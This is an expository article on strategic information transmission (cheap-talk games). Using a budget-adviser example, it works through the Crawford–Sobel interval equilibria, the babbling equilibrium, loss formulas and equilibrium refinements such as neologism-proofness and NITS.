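# Strategic information transfer between an informed sender and a receiver with partly conflicting interests

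## A sender who knows, a receiver who acts

Game theorists study strategic information transfer, in which one party knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the two would not choose quite the same action. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments and theory, lists applications to legislative debate, credit ratings, stock reports and central bank announcements.

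Suppose a client hires an adviser to find out how much to spend on a project, and the adviser learns that the right budget is 60. The client wants to spend exactly that, but the adviser likes big projects and would prefer 70. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, uses a public project of this kind as the typical case: both sides want spending to be close to the target, but the informed side prefers more. The client can't check the figure. If the client believes every report, the adviser will say 70. If the client learns to subtract 10, the adviser can say 80, and can offset any other discount in the same way. Still, their interests partly agree, since neither wants a budget of 5 or 300. The problem is to determine how much the client can learn from the adviser.

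### The rules

A state θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both parties know. The sender (here the adviser) sees θ and chooses a message m. The receiver (the client) sees m but not θ, and chooses an action a. The sender then gets a payoff of u_S(a, θ) and the receiver gets u_R(a, θ).

The message m appears in neither payoff, which is the formal mark of cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that such talk can still matter because people respond to it and their responses affect payoffs, even though the talk has no direct effect on them. They call the conclusion that it can't matter a verbal confusion.

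For the budget, the usual payoffs are u_R = −(a − θ)² and u_S = −(a − θ − b)². The bias b is the fixed distance between the actions the sender and receiver want in the same state. With θ = 60 and b = 10, a budget of 60 gives the client a payoff of 0 and the adviser −100, and a budget of 70 reverses these payoffs. The client knows b but not θ, and makes no promise in advance about how to respond to each report.

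In this game, a message means whatever the receiver can infer from the sender's choice to send it. Farrell and Rabin point out that a sender could say "swordfish" in one state and "sauerkraut" in the other and lose nothing, as long as the receiver understood the code.

### Beliefs and equilibrium

Farrell and Rabin's example has two states and two actions. Sally, the sender, knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco, the receiver, is a company that must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job, and it initially thinks the two abilities are equally likely. Each cell gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's.

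| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Let p be the probability Rayco assigns to Sally having high ability. The demanding job earns Rayco p on average, and the undemanding job earns 3(1 − p), so Rayco offers the demanding job only if p is at least 3/4. Without further information, p is 1/2, so Rayco gives Sally the undemanding job.

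Now Sally speaks. Bayes' rule tells Rayco how far to move. The probability of a state θ after a message m is

P(θ | m) = P(θ) · P(m | θ) / Σ P(θ′) · P(m | θ′),

where P(θ) is the prior probability of the state, P(m | θ) is the probability that the sender sends m in that state, and the sum runs over all states θ′. Say that Sally always claims high ability when she has it, and also claims it half the time when she hasn't. The claim then lifts p to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. Rayco has learned something, but not enough to change its offer. If a low-ability Sally makes the claim only one time in five, p rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or 5/6, and the claim wins the demanding job. The words are identical in the two cases. Only the chance that the wrong Sally would say them has changed.

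But why would Sally lie at one rate and not another? Bayes' rule takes her behaviour as given, and her behaviour depends on what Rayco will do with her words. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium settles both together. It consists of a strategy for the sender, a strategy for the receiver and a set of beliefs, and it has to meet three conditions:

- In every state, the sender sends only messages that give the best available payoff, given how the receiver responds.
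- After every message, the receiver takes an action that is best given the receiver's beliefs.
- Those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule whenever the message is one that the sender actually sends with some probability.

The last condition does not determine the receiver's belief after a message m that nobody ever sends, because the denominator of the formula is then zero. The definition allows any belief in that case, though the receiver must still act sensibly on some belief. This freedom can matter a lot in games with costly messages, but it hardly matters in cheap talk. As Blume and colleagues explain, the receiver can treat an unsent message like one of the messages in use without changing the outcome.

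If Rayco believes Sally, she does better by telling the truth than by lying. She gets 2 instead of 0 if her ability is high, and 1 instead of 0 if it is low. Her honesty gives Sally an average of 1.5 and Rayco an average of 2. If she said nothing, Sally would average 0.5 and Rayco 1.5.

Farrell and Rabin then change one entry so that the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally even when her ability is low, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors performance closely. Honesty now fails, since a low-ability Sally would claim high ability to get 2 instead of 1. More complicated schemes fail too. Rayco's beliefs after the messages Sally sends must average to the prior of 1/2, so at least one message leaves p at 1/2 or lower and leads to the undemanding job for certain. If another message gave her any chance of the demanding job, Sally would send that one whatever her ability, and the first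 message would go unused. So Rayco always gives her the undemanding job. Sobel states the general result that if the sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same way in every state (ties aside), the receiver takes only one action in equilibrium.

Talk, then, can inform the receiver only if what the sender wants varies with the truth. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, interprets a cheap-talk message in equilibrium as meaning that the sender prefers the response it will bring to any other the sender could bring about.

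### Shared interests, opposed interests

If the sender and receiver have the same payoffs, full revelation is an equilibrium. The sender reports the state θ, and the receiver believes the report and takes the best action for θ. That action is also the sender's favourite, so a lie could only lead to a worse outcome. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that the payoffs needn't be equal, as long as both parties rank the actions in the same order in each state.

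The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known example in 1969. The sexton of the Old North Church sees whether the British troops are staying home, setting out by land or setting out by sea, and hangs no lantern, one lantern or two. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and decides what warning to give, if any. In Blume and colleagues' version, the three states are equally likely and both men get 8 if the action fits the state and 0 otherwise, so with a working code they always get 8.

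They could also do much worse and still be in equilibrium. Suppose the sexton hangs lanterns at random. Revere learns nothing from them, so a best reply is to ignore them and always take the same action. Since Revere ignores the lanterns, the sexton loses nothing by hanging them at random. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and each man gets 8/3 on average. The argument didn't depend on the payoffs, so every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium (provided the receiver has some best action to take on the prior alone). Farrell and Rabin think it absurd as a prediction where two people share a language and have no reason to lie. This seems right, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't rule it out. There are also equilibria in between. In one, the sexton uses one signal for two of the states and another for the third, and each man gets 16/3 on average.

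At the other extreme, u_S = −u_R, so whatever one party gains the other loses. The sender can then do no better than babble. To prove this, let v be the most the receiver can earn on average with no information, by taking the single best action given the prior.

1. The receiver can always ignore the message and take that action. So no equilibrium gives the receiver less than v, and none gives the sender more than −v.
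2. The sender can always send the same message in every state. The receiver then responds in the same way in every state, and no response of that sort earns the receiver more than v on average. So no equilibrium gives the sender less than −v.

The sender therefore gets exactly −v in every equilibrium, which is also the payoff from babbling. Wolitzky warns that it isn't enough for the two parties to rank the actions in opposite order. With three actions, both may still prefer a coin toss between the extremes to the middle action, which gives them a common interest.

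The adviser and the client sit between these extremes. In a budget version of Wolitzky's example with four equally spaced states, the project deserves 0, 25, 50 or 75, and the client funds whatever figure the adviser names. An adviser with a bias of 10 will tell the truth, because the true figure is 10 below what the adviser wants and the next figure up is 15 above it. With a bias of 20, the true figure is 20 too low and the next is only 5 too high, so the adviser exaggerates and a sensible client stops believing the figures. The adviser starts to exaggerate once the bias exceeds 12.5, half the gap between neighbouring states. This threshold shrinks as the grid gets finer. If θ can take any value on a continuous scale, any positive bias rules out complete honesty, and the sender can credibly reveal at most an interval containing θ.

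All of this concerns cheap talk, but there are other ways to send information. A costly signal, such as education in Michael Spence's model of the job market, can persuade because some senders find it harder to produce than others. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, like Sobel's pianist, who can prove a level of skill by playing but cannot prove the lack of any greater skill. With commitment, the sender announces a reporting rule before learning the state and must follow it.

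### Where the model came from

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared in 1960, when game theory had its clearest results for zero-sum games such as chess. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), Schelling insisted that nearly every decision involving several people mixes common and conflicting interests. This was less obvious then than it sounds now. In a preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) describes a scholar who had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had thought of them as separable rather than as parts of one structure. Lewis built on Schelling's work on coordination to argue that language itself is a convention, and the lantern example comes from that argument.

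A separate line of work began between 1966 and 1968, when Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote a series of reports, at the initiative of the US disarmament agency, on repeated games in which only one of the two players knows the state. In *Games with incomplete information*, Forges (2019) describes the worry behind the reports, which was that the American side would reveal its information by using it.

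Schelling had already seen that talk works very differently under shared and under opposed interests. According to Wolitzky, the cases in between prompted Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to write their paper. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) puts the state on a line, gives the sender a bias and works out every equilibrium. It became the standard model. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey had been working independently on a similar game, and circulated *A Two-Person Game of Information Transmission* as a discussion paper dated March 1980. The version published in a journal (Green and Stokey, 2007) treats an organisation of two people, one who gathers information and passes it on and one who decides. They may disagree about how good the outcomes are and, unlike Crawford and Sobel's players, about how likely the states were to begin with.

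### A plant, a controller and an attacker

In control engineering, an attacker may forge the signals that a controller relies on. The controller steers a physical process, called the plant, such as a power grid or a drone. A sensor measures the plant's condition, and the controller reads the measurement and sends an input back. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) starts from the simplest version, X_{k+1} = aX_k + U_k + W_k. The plant's condition at the next step, X_{k+1}, is its present condition X_k times a fixed number a, plus the controller's input U_k and a random disturbance W_k. The number a, called the open-loop gain, describes how the plant's condition would carry over from one step to the next if nobody controlled it. An attacker who has broken into the network can read the signals and replace them, sending the controller false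 sensor readings while driving the plant towards damage. In this model the controller knows a, because its tuning took far longer than the attacker has had to watch. The attacker sees every reading and input but has to estimate a from them. Once the attack starts, though, only the attacker sees the plant's true condition, and the controller has to judge from the readings it receives whether they are genuine. If it decides they are not, it shuts the plant down, so the attacker needs forgeries good enough to pass a check by a controller that knows a.

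## Why a biased sender reports only intervals

Suppose the right amount to spend on the project in the budget example is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 200, and the adviser still wants 10 more than that amount. In the most detailed equilibrium, the adviser sends one of only three messages, in round figures "below 27", "between 27 and 93" or "above 93", and the client responds by spending 13, 60 or 147. Both would gain on average from a more detailed code, but they can't sustain one in equilibrium.

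In equilibrium, the sender divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. Crawford and Sobel proved that this holds for a wide range of payoffs and distributions.

### The assumptions

The state θ lies between 0 and 1, and the action a is a number. On this scale a project that deserves 60 out of 200 has θ = 0.3, and the adviser's bias of 10 becomes b = 1/20. The distribution of θ has a density, so no single value has positive probability. Their payoffs are smooth functions of a and θ. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, restate the other conditions, which in the notation used here (with i standing for S or R) are:

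- **Single-peaked payoffs:** ∂²u_i/∂a² < 0, and in each state some action makes ∂u_i/∂a equal to zero. Each party therefore has one ideal action in each state, a_S(θ) for the sender and a_R(θ) for the receiver, and likes an action less the further it lies from the ideal on either side.
- **Higher states call for higher actions:** ∂²u_i/∂a∂θ > 0. A little more action is worth more to both parties when θ is higher, so both ideals rise with θ.
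- **Ideal points never coincide:** a_S(θ) > a_R(θ) in every state. The sender always wants more than the receiver does.

The quadratic payoffs from the budget example meet all three conditions, with a_R(θ) = θ and a_S(θ) = θ + b. The theorem also applies when the bias varies with θ, as with an adviser who wants 5 more than the receiver does for small projects and 30 more for large ones.

The proof depends on the state and the action each having one dimension. It works by cutting the scale at a point and comparing the states below with the states above, which makes sense only if the states have an order. With several issues, a sender may have other ways to be believed. Sobel describes a result by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which the sender can credibly say which of two quantities is larger, even when nothing the sender said about either one alone would be credible.

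### Small lies rule out full honesty

The adviser who would say 70 instead of 60 is typical. With quadratic payoffs, if the receiver believes whatever the sender says, a sender in state θ claims θ + b, or 1 if θ + b exceeds 1.

The other payoffs covered by the theorem give the same result. Full revelation is an equilibrium only if no sender prefers the action that follows a report of a different state. The receiver's ideal action changes continuously with the state, so for any θ below 1 there is a slightly higher state θ′ whose ideal action a_R(θ′) lies above a_R(θ) but still below a_S(θ). A sender who observes θ prefers a_R(θ′), because it is closer to the sender's peak than a_R(θ) and on the same side of it, and therefore claims θ′. The same argument rules out exact reporting within any interval of states, however short, because a sender there would gain by reporting a slightly higher state.

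On a continuous scale, unlike on the grid of four budgets, the sender can always find a lie small enough to benefit from. The parties can still keep the receiver's possible actions far enough apart to deter lying, but only by using few messages.

### Why the actions are few and the states form intervals

Wolitzky gives a short proof that the receiver's actions must be well apart in every equilibrium. Since u_R has a single peak, the receiver has one best action for any belief and never needs to randomise. Take any two actions that the receiver takes after messages the sender uses, and call the lower one a_L and the higher one a_H.

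1. In some state the sender chooses a message that leads to a_L, and in another state chooses one that leads to a_H. The sender's preference between the two actions changes continuously with the state, so there is a state θ* in which the sender is indifferent between them.
2. The sender's payoff has a single peak, so an indifferent sender's ideal action a_S(θ*) must lie between a_L and a_H.
3. Higher states call for higher actions, so the sender prefers a_L in every state below θ* and a_H in every state above it. A receiver who takes a_L therefore knows that θ is at most θ*, and one who takes a_H knows that θ is at least θ*.
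4. The receiver's ideal also rises with the state. It follows that a_L is no higher than a_R(θ*), and a_H is no lower.
5. Both ideals in state θ* thus lie between a_L and a_H, so the two actions are at least as far apart as the two ideals.

The third assumption limits the number of actions. The ideals never coincide, and they vary continuously over a scale that includes both its end points, so the distance between them has a minimum ε greater than zero. All the receiver's actions lie between a_R(0) and a_R(1), and only finitely many points fit in that range if each is at least ε from the next. If the ideals met in even one state, ε would be zero and this argument would not rule out actions bunching there. The argument also needs a bounded range, which a Gaussian state does not have.

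With quadratic payoffs and b = 1/20, a spacing of 1/20 allows up to 21 actions, but this bound is crude because the true maximum is three.

The intervals follow from step 3. If states 0.2 and 0.4 both lead to the same action, then 0.3 must lead to it too. If 0.3 led to a higher action, the state that separates the two actions would have to be at most 0.3 and at least 0.4, which is impossible. A lower action is impossible for the same reason, since the separating state would have to be at least 0.3 and at most 0.2. So the states that lead to any one action form an interval, and these intervals lie end to end from 0 to 1.

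This proof does not depend on how many messages the language contains or how elaborate they are. An adviser who hands over a thousand-page report can convey no more than one who says "low", "middle" or "high". The sender could even name a precise figure, as long as they pick it at random from the interval that contains the truth. Crawford and Sobel describe this as the sender introducing noise.

### What an equilibrium has to satisfy

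Write the ends of the intervals as 0 = θ_0 < θ_1 < … < θ_N = 1, and let a_i be the receiver's best action when all it knows is that the state lies between θ_{i−1} and θ_i. The intervals form an equilibrium exactly when a sender on each inner boundary is indifferent between the actions on either side:

u_S(a_i, θ_i) = u_S(a_{i+1}, θ_i) for i = 1, …, N − 1.

As Wolitzky notes, indifference at the boundaries is enough to deter every lie in every state, as an equilibrium requires. Higher states call for higher actions, so if a sender at θ_i is indifferent between two actions, any sender above θ_i strictly prefers the higher action and any sender below strictly prefers the lower one.

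By the same theorem, the number of intervals has a maximum, N_max, and the game has at least one equilibrium with each number of intervals from 1 to N_max. The equilibrium with one interval is the babbling equilibrium.

### Each interval is 4b longer than the last

With quadratic payoffs and a uniform distribution, the equilibria can be worked out by hand. The receiver's best action is the average state given the message, which for a uniform distribution is the midpoint of the interval:

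a_i = (θ_{i−1} + θ_i)/2.

A sender on the boundary θ_i wants θ_i + b. The payoff depends only on the distance from that ideal, so indifference means that the ideal lies halfway between the two actions:

θ_i + b = (a_i + a_{i+1})/2 = (θ_{i−1} + 2θ_i + θ_{i+1})/4.

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

θ_{i+1} − θ_i = (θ_i − θ_{i−1}) + 4b.

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, up to ℓ + 4b(N − 1). They have to add up to 1, which means

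Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

*Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026) uses the same construction and writes the boundaries directly as θ_i = i/N + 2b·i(i − N). The first term alone would give equal intervals. The second is negative for every inner boundary, so the bias lowers them all.

### Three messages at a bias of 1/20

For a bias of b = 1/20, each interval is 1/5 of a unit longer than the one before. With N = 3 intervals, the first has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, so the other two have lengths 1/3 and 8/15.

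| Message | States | Length | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 | 1/3 | 3/10 |
| High | 7/15 to 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 |

Converting to sixtieths makes the lower boundary, 2/15, easier to check. A sender in state 2/15 (8/60) wants 8/60 + 3/60 = 11/60. "Low" leads to 4/60 and "middle" to 18/60, both 7/60 away from what the sender wants. Slightly below the boundary, in state 6/60, the sender wants 9/60 and prefers "low", which misses by 5/60, to "middle", which misses by 9/60. Slightly above it, in state 12/60, the sender wants 15/60 and prefers "middle", which misses by only 3/60.

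A fourth interval won't fit. Even if the first had no length, the other three would need lengths of 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5, which add up to more than 1.

The low reports are much more precise because advisers just below the boundary exaggerate, which pushes the boundary down. Suppose the adviser and the client start with two equal halves, and the client chooses 1/4 after "low" and 3/4 after "high". An adviser in state 0.48 wants 0.53, which is closer to 3/4 than to 1/4, and so says "high", as does every adviser above 0.45. Once the client realises this, "high" means anything from 0.45 up, and the client's best responses fall to 0.225 and 0.725. Now advisers above 0.425 say "high" as well. If the two keep adjusting, the boundary falls towards 0.4, where the actions are 0.2 and 0.7. An adviser at 0.4 wants 0.45, exactly halfway between these actions, so the boundary stops moving and the two intervals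 form an equilibrium.

The temptation to exaggerate makes the upper interval longer and the lower one shorter. A sender just below a boundary would like a slightly higher action, but the next message up covers such a long interval that it would lead to an action that is much too high. In the three-message equilibrium, an adviser whose project deserves 90 out of 200 wants 100. Saying "high" would lead to 147, so the adviser accepts 60, which is closer to 100. If the sender wanted a lower action than the receiver, the more precise reports would be at the top.

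### How many intervals fit

An equilibrium with N intervals exists if the first length is positive, that is, if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, a study with language models as senders, solve this inequality for the largest whole number that satisfies it:

N_max = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For b = 1/20 the expression inside the brackets is about 2.7, which gives three. Their study uses biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, for which the formula gives seven, four, three and two intervals. The boundaries show how differently those intervals can be spread.

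| Bias b | Most intervals | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none |

The maximum number of intervals grows roughly in proportion to 1/√(2b) as the bias b shrinks. Cutting the bias by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, raises the maximum only about tenfold, from 7 to 71.

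The number of intervals is also a poor guide to how much the receiver learns. At b = 0.08 there are three intervals, but the first covers only about 1% of the scale, so nearly all the information comes from the other two. As b rises towards 1/12, the first interval shrinks to nothing, so almost no information is lost when the maximum number of intervals drops from three to two at 1/12.

Kishishita and Tsujita study a case in which the bias depends on what the two parties have been told. An employee knows the circumstances of a project, and a manager decides how ambitious to make it. The employee wants a more ambitious project than the manager does, and the difference is proportional to the employee's expected potential. A favourable assessment of that potential, seen by both, therefore increases the bias and can reduce the number of messages the employee can credibly send. Kishishita and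 Tsujita find that the firm should always publish the full assessment if the underlying conflict is small enough or large enough. At intermediate levels of conflict, the firm can do better by withholding part of the assessment, even if it and the manager want the same thing.

Communication ends at b = 1/4. An equilibrium with two intervals has its boundary at 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.02 when b = 0.24 and zero when b = 1/4. For b above 1/4, babbling is the only equilibrium outcome. The same is true at exactly 1/4, with one technical exception: a sender in state 0 is indifferent between revealing it and sending the same message as in every other state. Chen and colleagues mention the equilibrium in which the sender reveals state 0, but set it aside. State 0 has probability zero, so this doesn't change what the receiver can expect to learn.

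On the budget scale, the adviser becomes useless to the client at a bias of 50, even though the two still agree that a project deserving 200 should get far more than one deserving nothing. With no information, the client spends 100. An adviser whose project deserves nothing, and who wants a budget of more than 50, would rather get that 100 than be believed and get zero. If even this adviser won't report the truth, no low report can be credible.

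### Other distributions, and a mistake in the proof

For most other distributions and payoffs, the boundaries have no simple formula, but they can be found by trying different values x for the first boundary. The indifference condition then fixes the second boundary, the first two fix the third, and so on. If one of them equals 1, the result is an equilibrium. In the uniform case with b = 1/20, x = 2/15 gives boundaries at 2/15, 7/15 and 1, while x = 2/5 gives 2/5 and 1. Most other values of x leave a remainder at the top that is too short for another interval.

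Chen and colleagues use this procedure to show that if there is an equilibrium with N intervals, there is also one with every number of intervals between N and 1. They start with x at the first boundary of the N-interval equilibrium and increase it to 1. The number of complete intervals that fit falls from N to 1, never changing by more than one at a time. Whenever it changes, the last boundary is exactly at 1, so the intervals form an equilibrium.

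The original paper also had to show that if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with N − 1. Wolitzky locates a mistake in this step of the proof. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021), first circulated as a discussion paper in August 2019, Kono and Kandori use a counterexample to show that some statements in the existence proof are false. They then give a correct proof of the same theorem.

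The theorem is true and now has a valid proof. The arguments above for intervals and for a finite maximum don't use the faulty step. The uniform-quadratic case doesn't need it either, because the formula gives every partition explicitly, and if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1 for some N, it is also below 1 for any smaller N.

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium of each size, but there could be several. Crawford and Sobel ruled this out with an extra assumption, which Chen and colleagues call condition (M). Take two sequences of boundaries that both start at 0 and obey the indifference condition. If one has a higher first boundary, condition (M) requires all its later boundaries to be higher too. Only one sequence with N intervals can then end at exactly 1. The uniform-quadratic case satisfies the condition because raising the first boundary by some amount raises the second by twice as much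 and the third by three times as much. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, shows that for a class of payoff functions, uniqueness holds whenever the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function. Log-concave densities include the uniform density and the bell curve, but none with two separate humps.

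## What vagueness costs, and which equilibrium to expect

At a bias of 1/20, the game between the adviser and the client has three equilibria: one with three messages, one with two, and babbling. We can compare them by each party's expected loss, which is the average squared distance between the client's action and the action that party wanted.

### The loss with N intervals

When the client knows only that the state lies in an interval of length ℓ_i, it acts at the midpoint, and its average squared error is ℓ_i²/12, the variance of a uniform distribution of that length. The state falls in the interval with probability ℓ_i. The receiver's expected loss is therefore

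L_R = (ℓ_1³ + … + ℓ_N³)/12.

The lengths average 1/N and rise in steps of 4b, so ℓ_i = 1/N + d_i, with d_i = 2b(2i − N − 1). These deviations are symmetric around zero. Multiplying out the cubes and adding them up, the terms in d_i and d_i³ cancel, which leaves 1/N² + (3/N)·Σd_i². The sum Σd_i² equals 4b²N(N² − 1)/3, and so

L_R = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the error that N equal intervals would produce. The second is the extra error from unequal intervals, since lengthening one interval adds more error than shortening another removes.

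The sender wants θ + b, so the sender's loss is the average of (a − θ − b)², or L_R − 2b·E[a − θ] + b². Each action is the average of the states that lead to it, so a − θ averages zero and the middle term vanishes:

L_S = L_R + b².

| Outcome at b = 1/20 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
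| Full revelation (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 0.0025 |

On the budget scale, the square root of the client's average squared error is about 58 with babbling, 31 with two messages and 25 with three.

### The sender pays for the vagueness too

Full revelation would lower the expected loss of both adviser and client by 0.0159 each compared with the three-message equilibrium. Before learning what the project deserves, the adviser would therefore prefer to be honest and believed, even though the client would always spend 10 less than the adviser wants. Exaggeration doesn't raise the budget on average, because the client allows for it, and spending averages 100 in every equilibrium. Vagueness makes the budget miss the adviser's target by a varying amount instead of a steady 10, which is worse with squared losses. But an adviser who already knows the state would exaggerate if believed, so full revelation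 can't be an equilibrium.

When the bias is small, almost all of the sender's loss comes from vagueness. The maximum number of intervals is then roughly 1/√(2b), which makes each term of L_R about b/6 and the total about b/3. Disagreement adds only b² to the sender's loss. At b = 0.01, vagueness contributes 0.0033 and disagreement 0.0001.

### More intervals, and closer interests

Adding an interval makes the existing ones more unequal, so it could in principle do harm. The formula gives the change exactly. Going from N − 1 intervals to N lowers both parties' losses by

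((2N − 1)/12) · (1/(N²(N − 1)²) − 4b²).

This is positive when 2bN(N − 1) < 1, which is also the condition for N intervals to fit. Every interval that fits therefore helps both parties.

Crawford and Sobel proved two results of this kind for more general payoffs and distributions. Before the sender learns the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals to any other. If they play that equilibrium, the receiver does better as the two parties' interests move closer together. Both results require condition (M) in addition to the basic assumptions, and the uniform-quadratic case meets it.

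In that case the second result follows from the formulas, since a larger bias raises the loss for any given N and lowers the number of intervals that fit. The table shows the equilibrium with the most intervals at each of four biases. Its last column comes from Hasani Balyani and colleagues, who divide the scale into 20 equal bins and calculate the share of the information about the state's bin that the message carries.

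| Bias b | Intervals | Receiver's loss | Reduction from babbling | Share of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 96% | 53% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 84% | 33% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 68% | 22% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 58% | 18% |

The two measures differ because a coarse message removes the biggest errors first. At b = 0.12 the adviser can say little more than "low" or "high", but that removes more than half of the client's squared error.

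### Both prefer it in advance, but the sender speaks later

Applied work usually assumes that the parties play the equilibrium with the most intervals, usually because both prefer it before the sender learns the state. Chen and colleagues do not find this compelling, because the sender already knows the state before talking, and senders in different states want different equilibria. Whenever there are several equilibria, babbling gives the sender in some state exactly the action they want. In our example, an adviser whose project deserves 90 wants the client to spend 100, which is what an uninformed client spends, while the three-message equilibrium gives only 60. More than a fifth of advisers, those whose projects deserve between 70 and about 113, prefer babbling to the three-message equilibrium.

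Chen and colleagues also object to the common name for this equilibrium, "most informative". Extra messages usually move the existing boundaries instead of adding new ones between them. With two messages, the boundary is at 80, so the client can tell a project that deserves 70 from one that deserves 90. The client can't tell them apart with three messages, because both projects fall between the boundaries at 27 and 93. A client who only needed to know whether a project deserved more than 80 would prefer the two-message equilibrium.

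### Why the usual refinements do nothing

Game theorists had tests for implausible equilibria well before this, but they designed them for costly signals. The best known is the intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps. Suppose a worker has a level of education that no worker chooses in equilibrium, and only an able worker could gain by choosing it. The employer should then conclude that the worker is able. If the able worker would profit from that conclusion, the equilibrium fails the test.

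Such tests restrict what the receiver may believe after an unused message, but in cheap talk every message may be used. A babbling adviser can pick words at random from the whole dictionary, whatever the state. The client then has some chance of hearing any word, so Bayes' rule determines what the client believes after each one. The same holds in the other equilibria if the adviser divides the dictionary into two or three lists and picks at random from the one that fits the state.

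Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, gets around this by letting the sender also destroy money in public, at a cost that doesn't depend on the state. D1, a widely used relative of the intuitive criterion, still has no effect, but a stronger version does. The equilibria that pass the stronger version approach the one with the most intervals as the amount available for burning shrinks to zero, provided condition (M) holds. Kartik advises caution about using this result to choose among cheap-talk equilibria, because the stronger version is demanding.

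### New words

*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (Farrell, 1993) starts from the fact that people already share a language. The receiver can therefore understand a message that no sender uses in equilibrium, and only has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell called such a message a neologism. The neologism "the state is in X" is credible if the senders who would gain, compared with the equilibrium, when the receiver believes it and acts accordingly are exactly those whose state is in X. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

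This rules out some silly equilibria. Suppose Paul Revere ignores the lanterns and always warns of an attack by land. If the sexton shouts "by sea" and Revere believes him, the sexton gains only when the British really are coming by sea, so Revere has good reason to believe him.

Unfortunately, requiring equilibria to be neologism-proof also eliminates sensible ones. In the three-message equilibrium, "high" covers everything from 93 to 200 and leads to a budget of 147. Suppose an adviser says, "This one deserves more than 151." A client who believed that would spend about 176. An adviser right at 151 wants 161, about halfway between the two budgets. Only advisers above 151 prefer 176 to what they already get, so the neologism is credible and the equilibrium fails. Chen and colleagues report that in the uniform-quadratic case, whenever there is more than one equilibrium, none is neologism-proof.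 A related test by Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite also eliminates every equilibrium there, while one by Rabin eliminates none.

What goes wrong is easier to see in a two-type game of Farrell's, which Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, sets out with these payoffs for the sender:

| Sender's type | Receiver is sure it is type 1 | Receiver is sure it is type 2 | Receiver can't tell |
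|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Babbling is the only equilibrium, and it gives type 1 a payoff of 0 and type 2 a payoff of 2. The neologism "I am type 1" is credible by Farrell's definition because, if believed, it would raise type 1's payoff to 2 and lower type 2's to 1. But if type 1 always says it, then a sender who doesn't say it must be type 2 and gets 0. Type 2 would then rather say it and get 1, so the receiver can no longer believe it.

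The adviser's neologism has the same flaw. If advisers above 151 have their own message, "high" means 93 to 151, and the client responds with about 122. An adviser at 150, who wants 160, would then claim to be above 151. Farrell's test compares the neologism with the old equilibrium, which assumes that the old messages keep their meaning after some senders stop using them.

### The sender who would rather be identified

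The condition that Chen and colleagues propose instead concerns only the sender in the lowest state. An equilibrium satisfies "no incentive to separate", or NITS, if this sender likes its outcome at least as much as being identified:

u_S(a_1, 0) ≥ u_S(a_R(0), 0),

where a_1 is the action that follows the lowest message.

An adviser whose project deserves nothing wants a budget of 10. If the client knew the project was worthless, the budget would be zero, which is 10 too little for the adviser. In the three-message equilibrium, the client spends 13 after "low". That is only 3 too much, so the adviser doesn't want to be identified. With two messages, "low" leads to a budget of 40, which is 30 too much, so the adviser would rather admit that the project is worthless. Babbling is worse still, with a budget of 100. Only the three-message equilibrium passes the test that this adviser must not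 want to be identified.

The general uniform-quadratic case works the same way. If the first interval has length ℓ, the lowest sender gets ℓ/2, wants b and would get 0 if identified, so the equilibrium passes when ℓ is at most 4b. Substituting the formula for ℓ gives 2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1, which is the condition under which another interval won't fit. The lowest sender would therefore rather be identified only when the first interval is long enough to leave room for another below it.

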